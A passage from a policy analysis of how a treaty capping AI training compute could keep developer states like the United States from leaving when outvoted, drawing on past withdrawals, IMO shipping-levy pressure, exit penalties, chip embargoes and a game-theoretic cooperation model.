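The memorandum names the bodies but does not describe their powers. Whether each could bind the United States depends on its own rules, and some cases are debatable. Only the International Tropical Timber Organization clearly lets a majority make policy decisions that the other members must carry out. If its council cannot reach consensus, it decides by a double majority, counting the votes of timber producers and consumers separately. Its decisions mostly concern projects, studies and budgets, and it does not limit how much timber a country may cut or buy. Several other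 organisations on the list can set dues or change their internal rules by vote.

Roughly 25 of the 66 mainly do research or give advice, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, and the Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutional law. Most of the other 40 or so finance projects, train officials, coordinate other agencies or host discussions. The climate convention is an exception because it is a treaty, but its amendments bind only the parties that accept them. Another exception is the court completing the work of the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. The Security Council created it, and its judges can issue binding orders.

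Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that two of the 66, the UN University and a board of UN agency heads, have no member states. The United States could therefore stop funding them or taking part in their work, but could not withdraw as a member.

The withdrawals continued in September, when the US administration left a European body that monitors anti-corruption measures, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). The American vote against the UN's AI panel, which only summarises research, fits the same pattern.

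The table gives the explanation that best fits each departure.

| Departure | Could a majority bind the state? | Had it lost important votes? | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, whaling, 1992 | Yes, as it had not objected | Yes | Lost votes |
| Japan, whaling, 2019 | Yes, after it withdrew its objection | Yes | Lost votes |
| United States, ILO, 1977 | No | Yes, on symbolic matters | Both |
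| United States, UNESCO, 1984, 2018 and 2026 | No | Yes, on symbolic matters | Mostly domestic politics |
| United States, WHO, 2026 | Yes, unless it rejected the rule | It cited none | Cost and domestic politics |
| United States, Paris Agreement, 2020 and 2026 | No | No | Domestic politics |
| United States, 66 bodies, 2026 | In one clear case | It cited none | Cost and ideology |

The list of 66 is good evidence that having little authority does not protect a body from withdrawal. It is much weaker evidence that authority makes no difference, because many international bodies only advise or coordinate. A president who picked 66 with no regard to their powers would also have ended up with mostly weak ones.

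### What the United States has kept

The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's count, which includes only those with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. Only six of the 66 bodies it is leaving under the January list meet this definition, the same researchers report in Good Authority, a political science publication. The list therefore covered about one in fifteen of the country's formal memberships. It included none of the most powerful organisations.

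Some of the organisations the United States stayed in give it special protection. It has a veto in the Security Council and can block the largest decisions at the IMF. At the World Bank it holds the biggest share of the votes, about 16 percent, and amending the Bank's founding articles takes 85 percent, so it can block an amendment alone. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that such organisations tend to suit American interests because the United States has so much power inside them.

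But the United States has kept many memberships that give it only one vote. It stayed in the UN after its lopsided defeat over the budget in 2007. The January list did not include the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the International Telecommunication Union, the Universal Postal Union or the World Trade Organization, whose members have equal votes but normally decide by consensus. Airlines, shipping companies and phone networks need common rules to operate abroad, so these organisations provide services that would be hard to replace. Those benefits seem to matter at least as much as the number of votes the United States holds.

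The United States left talks at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) on a costly system of charges on ships' emissions, which it expected a majority to adopt. In April 2025 an IMO committee approved the system by 63 votes to 16. The United States then threatened governments that supported it, and in October the members voted by 57 to 49 to postpone their decision for a year.

The United States had good reason to pressure the states that were voting instead of leaving the IMO, because American ships would have faced the charges in foreign ports even if their own government had rejected them. But companies can train models at home, so a developer state could escape a training ceiling immediately by leaving the regime. It would therefore have less reason to stay and pressure the other members.

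Nearly all this evidence concerns the United States. China has rarely left an international organisation. In 2016 a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China refused to accept the ruling but remained a party to the convention. A developer state that lost a vote on AI could likewise remain a member and ignore the ceiling, which would be harder for other states to detect than a formal exit.

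### What statistical studies find

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected data on 198 countries and 534 organisations, mostly from news reports. They found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Good Authority reports that these involved 127 countries and 90 organisations. Withdrawals have not become more common in recent years. The United States accounts for 18 past withdrawals and had never left more than two organisations in the same year.

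In the data, the two main predictors of a country leaving are that its preferences have moved away from those of the other members and that it is losing power relative to them. Nationalism and populism, which many commentators blame for recent exits, have no consistent link with withdrawal. Some populist governments have left organisations, but many others have stayed.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that governments often use exit to bargain. About 90 percent of threats to leave are not carried out. In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States, and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended. Two-thirds of actual withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change, according to Good Authority, and about half of the states that left an organisation later rejoined. The Netherlands left the whaling commission in 1959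 in a dispute over quotas and rejoined in 1962 after reforms.

Other members of an AI regime should therefore not assume that a developer state will carry out every threat to leave. But the high rate of return is less reassuring for AI than for whaling, because a developer state could train models far above the ceiling while it was out and still have them when it came back. The United States was out of the ILO for 27 months and out of UNESCO for almost 19 years after its first departure, and even 27 months would be long enough to train such models.

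A leading state's departure could also lead others to leave. Most withdrawals involve a single state, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that others are more likely to follow when a powerful state goes. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, eight countries left over the next five years. The researchers caution that states that follow may simply share the first state's complaint. In an AI regime, rivalry would give the remaining developer state another reason to leave.

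The finding about declining power suggests that the United States might become more likely to threaten to leave if its lead over China narrowed. A state whose influence is shrinking has reason to bargain hard now, while a rising state can wait for a better deal. In Intelsat, by contrast, the United States expected its lead to shrink and accepted less control later in return for more at the start. A declining leader may accept terms that are generous to others when it founds an organisation, but resent them once they take effect.

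The finding about preferences could support either explanation. A country that disagrees with most other members will probably lose more votes, but it will also dislike more of what the organisation does, even where it cannot be outvoted. If losing votes were the main cause of exits, disagreement should lead to more exits from organisations that decide by majority than from those where each member can block decisions.

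Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, tested something close to this. They used an earlier version of von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data, covering 188 withdrawals from 493 organisations between 1945 and 2014. They estimated how two ways of giving up control affected the chance that a member would announce its departure from an organisation in a given year. One is pooling, in which governments give up the ability to block decisions alone, and the other is delegation, in which they hand tasks to an independent body such as a secretariat.

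Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found that both pooling and delegation made exit more likely, especially for democracies. Pooling had a stronger effect on democracies when the other members' preferences differed sharply from their own and when most of those members were autocracies. The first explanation predicts this pattern, and these conditions fairly well describe the position of the United States in an assembly with one vote per state. They suggest that elected governments face more pressure from voters when they accept decisions they could not stop.

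One of their examples is the American decision to leave UNIDO in 1995, 17 years before Britain. As a major donor, the United States had expected to influence UNIDO's work, but most other members and UNIDO's staff resisted its demands. However, UNIDO could not regulate American industry, so leaving it was more like leaving UNESCO than leaving a body that sets a training ceiling.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, by contrast, find in their larger dataset that countries are no more likely to leave organisations with more authority or tougher enforcement, and they say they have tested this in several ways. The two results may differ partly because pooling is only one kind of authority. An organisation can have a strong secretariat and tough enforcement while every member keeps a veto over new rules. The studies also cover different periods, and Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's paper is a conference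 draft. Neither result settles how a leading state would respond to losing a vote on something vital.

Both studies also have a selection problem. Leading states tend to accept majority decisions only where they expect to win most of the votes or can tolerate losing. Where they expect to lose important votes, they demand a veto or stay out. Powerful organisations may therefore lose few members because governments resolved their concerns about voting before joining. If an organisation without those protections adopted binding majority votes, members might leave more often than they have in the past.

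### Whether binding votes would still add to the risk

If the United States leaves even advisory bodies, taking binding votes away from other states may do nothing to secure its participation. A government that regards any limit on AI as harmful would probably reject an advisory AI body too. The other states would then have given up their votes for nothing, much as their concessions on seabed mining failed to bring in the United States.

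Defenders of a developer veto can reply that binding power might still increase the risk of exit, even if some governments leave bodies that lack it. Both claims are consistent with the participation condition, qL ≤ b + c. An advisory body can do a member little damage, so L is close to zero. If the government thinks membership does slightly more harm than good (b = −2) and leaving would do it almost no harm (c = 1), it will leave under any voting rule.

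In the earlier example of a threshold regime, by contrast, the government valued membership and would tolerate up to a 30 percent chance of losing an important vote, so whether it stayed could depend on its voting power. Most of the 66 withdrawals resemble the advisory example, so we can learn a lot from them about governments that do not want a regime, but very little about how many defeats a willing member would tolerate.

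Better data could help show whether states leave because they are outvoted or because of domestic politics. For each organisation and year, researchers would need to record which votes a state lost, whether the results bound it, how much they harmed it, whether it could opt out, and whether its government changed. They could then compare states that narrowly lost a vote with states that narrowly won one. If exits became more common only after binding defeats, voting rules would probably be the cause. If exits followed changes of government equally often whether or not the organisation could bind its members, domestic politics would be the better explanation.

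Such data would be hard to collect, because many organisations decide by consensus and a government that expects to lose may never call a vote. The data would also need to include threats to leave, because a leading state that gets its way by making one does not appear among the withdrawals. Even a complete record would contain few cases of other members outvoting a leading state on a matter it considered vital to its security, because leading states have usually made sure such votes could not happen.

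## Whether leaving can be made costly enough to matter

Members of a threshold regime could also try to keep a developer state in by imposing larger losses on it if it leaves, which raises c in the participation condition, qL ≤ b + c. With b = 4 and L = 20, the state can tolerate up to a 30 percent chance of losing an important vote if c is 2, and up to 50 percent if c is 6.

Extra penalties for leaving are less effective at keeping a state that has just lost a vote and faces the full loss of 20. Penalties alone would have to reach 16 to stop it from leaving.

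Raising what a state would lose by leaving could do more to keep it in after a change of government. Suppose a new president thinks membership does slightly more harm than good, so that b falls from 4 to −2. If c, the state's loss from leaving, is 2, it would stay only if it could never be outvoted. If c is 6, it would tolerate a 20 percent chance of being outvoted.

However, a penalty only on departing members gives a state no reason to join, so with b back at 4 the limit for joining would stay at 20 percent. If members imposed the same penalty of 6 on every outsider, whether it had left or never joined, that limit would also rise to 50 percent. Penalties on all outsiders are therefore more useful, but some government has to impose them on the United States or China and face any retaliation.

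### Trade bans

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members unless they showed that they complied with its limits anyway, so it penalised them for using the controlled chemicals rather than for staying out. From 1990 members could not import the chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. Members also agreed to stop importing non-members' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992, shortly before that ban began.

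Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that the Montreal Protocol's threat to ban trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members was credible because members stood to gain by carrying it out. Without a ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the protocol and undercut producers inside it.

The United States and Western Europe were both members of the Montreal Protocol from the start, so the largest producers and consumers of the chemicals held most of the leverage. If the United States left an AI regime, the remaining members would have to put pressure on the largest producer. A ban on American models would also hurt the members that used them. If it hurt the members more than the United States, they might well decide to tolerate its departure, and Washington would know that.

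### Certifying countries

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest a related penalty. An international organisation would certify countries that regulate advanced AI properly, and states could refuse AI from uncertified countries. They compare this to states refusing flights from places that fail the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

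*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and would stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

In aviation, the penalty comes from the national authorities of countries with large markets. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the agency restored the rating in September 2023. Mexico would have found it much harder to sustain a similar downgrade of the United States. For AI, the EU has the most obvious market power among states that build no frontier models, and India, Japan and Brazil could add to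 it.

Members could block an uncertified company's chatbot fairly easily, at least for customers who obeyed the law. They would find it much harder to tell whether a foreign company had used an uncertified model to design a car or write its software. The Montreal Protocol's members faced the same problem with products such as electronics, which factories cleaned with ozone-destroying chemicals that left no trace. In 1993 they concluded that banning such products was not feasible.

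The United States can also use its own market to defend its technology companies. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A certificate that threatened American AI companies would probably provoke a stronger reaction. Europe might hold out longer because it depends less on the American market, but its governments would have to withstand American trade pressure for as long as the United States stayed out.

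### Chips and the machines that make them

Other states have more leverage over the supply of chips. Besides ASML in the Netherlands, the crucial companies include Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the fast memory that the most advanced AI chips use. Japanese companies dominate the supply of several specialised materials and machines, including the machines that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive chemicals.

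An embargo by the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could therefore badly damage American AI. But ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in San Diego, and chipmakers everywhere rely on American design software and equipment. The United States could cut off those supplies in response. All four also depend on it for military protection. Taiwan might not have a seat in the regime, because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state, although it joined the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory.

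The Netherlands and Japan have been more willing to use this leverage against China. Ho and colleagues note that both have joined the United States in restricting sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. But a penalty already in force cannot deter a state from leaving, because c includes only what the state would lose by leaving. Members would first have to give China better chips and machines as a benefit of membership, which they could later threaten to withdraw. The United States would have to agree, since it leads the current restrictions.

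China can also retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers ran short of simple but essential chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

A chip embargo would also work slowly. It would hinder the building of new data centres, but a departing state could keep training models on the chips it already had. Under the earlier assumptions about speed, a company with 100,000 H100s could reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about six hours. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government determined to leave could refuse. They also warn that bottlenecks in the chip supply chain are more likely to loosen the longer governments delay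 an agreement. TSMC has already begun making advanced Nvidia chips in Arizona.

### Benefits that a departing state would lose

Members could instead raise b by making membership more valuable, which, unlike exit penalties, also gives outsiders a reason to sign. If b rose from 4 to 8 while c stayed at 2, a member would tolerate a 50 percent chance of losing, the same as with the higher exit cost. A state deciding whether to join would tolerate a 40 percent chance instead of 20, even if members took no action against outsiders.

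Ho and colleagues propose making access to AI systems or computing power conditional on taking part in the regime. The systems could come from a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to members. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the most useful general models may also be the easiest to misuse, so sharing them widely could spread the danger the regime was meant to contain. Scher and colleagues would similarly offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

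These offers might attract Kenya or Indonesia, but they would do little to keep the United States in. American companies would build many of the models and own much of the infrastructure, so the United States would be the one providing the benefit. If it left, the other members could lose more than the United States would.

Other states could give the developer states information that they cannot easily get from each other. The United States and China each want to know what the other's data centres are doing, but neither would welcome the other's inspectors. Inspectors from countries that both governments trusted could give each of them reliable information about the other, and those countries would not need a frontier model to do this. A state that left would lose that information. The two governments would first have to agree on which countries were neutral, though, and they might still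 rely on their own spies.

### Notice and entry into force

A treaty can require a state to give notice before it leaves. The requirement alone is a small burden, but it gives other members time to respond, and the notice period may outlast the government that wanted to leave, as it did when Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from the World Health Organization. A president who gave a year's notice at a random point in a four-year term would, about three times out of four, still be in office when the notice period ended, so the United States would usually need a period longer than a year for an election to intervene.

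The departing state should still obey the ceiling during the notice period, and inspectors would have to stay in its data centres to confirm that it does. A government that expelled them would gain more time to train models than one that waited, so the notice period mainly restrains governments that care about leaving lawfully.

A treaty can also take effect only once particular states have joined. The Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications, from parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The first states to ratify therefore knew that they would not be bound until most of the large users were too. Such a rule can ensure that a treaty has enough members for their trade penalties to hurt from the first day, though it does not itself penalize leaving.

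An AI treaty could require its parties to hold 90 percent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers before it takes effect. On the earlier figures, it could not take effect unless both the United States (75 percent) and China (15 percent) joined. If the requirement were 80 percent, it could take effect without China, because the United States and all other countries together hold 85 percent.

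The drawback of making a state's membership essential is that the state can prevent the treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, including the United States and China, and it still has not done so. A holdout can also demand concessions in return for joining. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. The EU agreed to support Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization in May 2004, and Russia ratified the protocol that November.

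### What the other developer state would do

Even without penalties from third states, the United States would pay a price for leaving if China then abandoned the ceiling too. Aarne and Petrie estimate this cost with a model of two rival states that have agreed to limit AI. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it to get ahead. If one catches the other breaking it, both race without restrictions. The model uses four quantities:

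- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, measured on the same scale.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the state that breaks the agreement first goes on to win, provided there is no catastrophe.

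Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) on average, and cooperation holds when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Suppose winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, and the race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Multiplying 1.5 by the 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so a state gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is above about 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep the chance below that, because a rival that reacted at once would be almost level.

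They also say that above a certain P(doom), breaking the agreement never benefits a state, however good its chances of winning. They give that level as 1/U(W), but it should be 1 − 1/U(W). P(W|D) cannot exceed 1, so cooperation is safe at any P(W|D) once U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) falls below 1.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Highest chance of winning at which cooperation holds, if P(doom) is 0.1 | P(doom) above which cooperation always holds | Level printed in the paper |
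|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The error matters most when victory is very valuable. Under the printed rule, cooperation would be safe with a U(W) of 4 and a P(doom) of 0.3, but a state with an even chance of winning would get 1.4 on average by breaking the agreement and only 1 by keeping it.

The result also depends on how large governments believe the risk is. Aarne and Petrie support their 10 percent figure partly with a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. A president who put the risk near zero and valued victory twice as much as cooperation would break the agreement with only a slightly better than even chance of winning.

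A state that is already ahead is harder to satisfy. Aarne and Petrie argue that a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join, but with a U(W) of 1.5 it would do so only if P(doom) were above about 17 percent. They suggest that the second-place state could offer concessions to make cooperating more valuable to the leader.

Their model treats losing to a rival as being as bad as extinction, though they concede that states would probably prefer defeat. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the highest tolerable chance of winning in the main example would fall from 74 to 68 percent. The model also assumes that the agreement collapses after any detected violation, whereas real governments might argue over a refused inspection for months.

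Above all, the model omits third states and voting. No state other than the two developers can build frontier AI, punish a violation or change the limits, so neither developer can ever lose a vote. In a simple extension, if a lost vote reduced the value of staying from 1 to 0.8, the highest chance of winning the race at which a state would still stay would fall from 74 to 59 percent. A penalty worth 0.2, imposed on the violator by other states, would restore it to 74 percent. But a state that won the race might be powerful enough to escape the penalty, so other states would have to impose it early.

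In this model, a developer state's main reasons to cooperate are its rival's response and the dangers of a race, and penalties from other states can only add to them. Those penalties could persuade a state to stay if it was nearly indifferent, but they could do little to deter one that was confident of winning and did not take the danger seriously.

### Pressure on the voters

A state that would lose more by leaving would not necessarily obey when outvoted. At the International Maritime Organization, the United States stayed a member and gave other states more to lose by voting against it.

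The shipping plan, the Net-Zero Framework, would have charged ships $100 or $380 per tonne of excess emissions, depending on how far they missed their targets. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* cites an estimate that this would raise $11–12 billion a year between 2028 and 2030, some of it for developing countries. The United States left the talks on 9 April 2025 and warned of "reciprocal measures", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. Members still approved the plan later that week.

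Member states still had to adopt the UN's proposed global carbon tax in October. *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (Mcarthur, 2025) reported that on 10 October the US secretaries of state, energy and transportation said they were considering visa restrictions and other actions against countries that supported it. The administration also threatened port fees and sanctions on officials.

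Some of the pressure was apparently personal. Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues (2025), in *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, spoke to eight European envoys, officials and observers, who confirmed that delegates had reported being threatened. One official described summonses to the US embassy and threats that relatives would lose their visas. The sources were all anonymous, but SpaceDaily reported that the organisation's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said publicly that he had "never experienced that kind of meeting" there in 28 years.

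On 17 October members voted by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to put off the decision for a year. Saudi Arabia proposed the delay, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025), although The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) says the organisation's secretariat suggested it. At least 14 of the 63 states that had approved the plan in April did not vote against the delay, and China, India and Kenya voted for it. If five of the delay's supporters had voted against it, it would have failed, so the United States did not need to frighten many governments.

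Economic concerns contributed to the result along with the threats. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea told Dialogue Earth that they worried about the cost of imports and did not know how members would share the money. One research group estimated that the plan would raise the cost of transporting goods by around 5 percent in 2028 and at least 20 percent by 2035. The vote totals do not show how many votes changed because of the threats and how many because of such concerns.

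The United States and Saudi Arabia had also tried to require governments to accept the plan explicitly. The organisation normally assumes that governments accept an adopted rule unless enough of them object. BIMCO (2025), an association of shipping companies, says that a vote on this change was close when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn. Under the change, a government could have obstructed the plan by doing nothing.

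American pressure continued in 2026. In March the United States asked members to stop considering the plan entirely, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework*. At a meeting that ended on 1 May, members kept the plan but agreed to consider changes. In *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, State Department spokesman Pigott (2026) claimed that an American-led coalition had forced members to negotiate on alternatives. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* reported that in September observers still thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system of charges.

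Despite that support, on 30 November the organisation gave the day reserved for the adoption vote to an ordinary committee meeting. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) said this would push any adoption into 2027. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that members deferred adoption for a second time on 4 December, although most backed the plan's main design.

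They did approve a weaker text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the text leaves the new emissions targets open. The text would also let companies invest in cleaner shipping, perhaps at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The measures would start in 2029 at the earliest, rather than 2027. Tonga objected that the text merely delayed the main arguments until the next session, and Tuvalu's foreign minister said island states were willing to "bring the fight elsewhere", such as to the International Court of Justice.

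Leaving would not have spared American ships the charges, and a high exit cost would likewise make leaving a poor way for a developer state to escape a training ceiling. But a higher exit cost would also increase what the state would be willing to spend on bribes and threats to win an important vote. In the example used for the participation condition, winning such a vote instead of losing it and leaving is worth b + c to the state, which is 6 when the exit cost c is 2 and 10 when c is 6.

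### What other states could do by themselves

Voters would need protection from retaliation, and some of them could provide it without help from a developer state. Since December 2023 the EU has had a law that lets it retaliate jointly when a foreign government uses economic pressure to influence a member's decisions. A threshold regime could extend this protection to all voters, so that the United States could not punish Kenya for its vote without risking access to European customers. Kenya might reasonably doubt that Europe would start a trade dispute on its behalf, so members should agree on the response before any vote.

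The EU and other large markets could also refuse uncertified AI services without needing a developer state's help. This is probably the strongest penalty they could impose on the United States alone. It would work best if members could switch to models from companies that obeyed the ceiling, but those models would tend to be less capable, and voters and businesses would notice.

A chip embargo would be more powerful, but the suppliers are unlikely to attempt one against the United States. They would probably act against China, with American support, as some do now. Either state could therefore help punish the other for leaving, although China has less control over the chip supply chain and would have to rely more on materials such as rare earths. If both left together, the remaining members would have to impose penalties without the help of either the American or the Chinese market.

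Most states that don't develop frontier AI could not impose any of these penalties themselves. Niger buys few AI services and makes no chipmaking equipment, so penalties for ignoring its vote would depend on the EU, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would want a say in when to impose the penalties, and they might refuse to defend a limit they had voted against.
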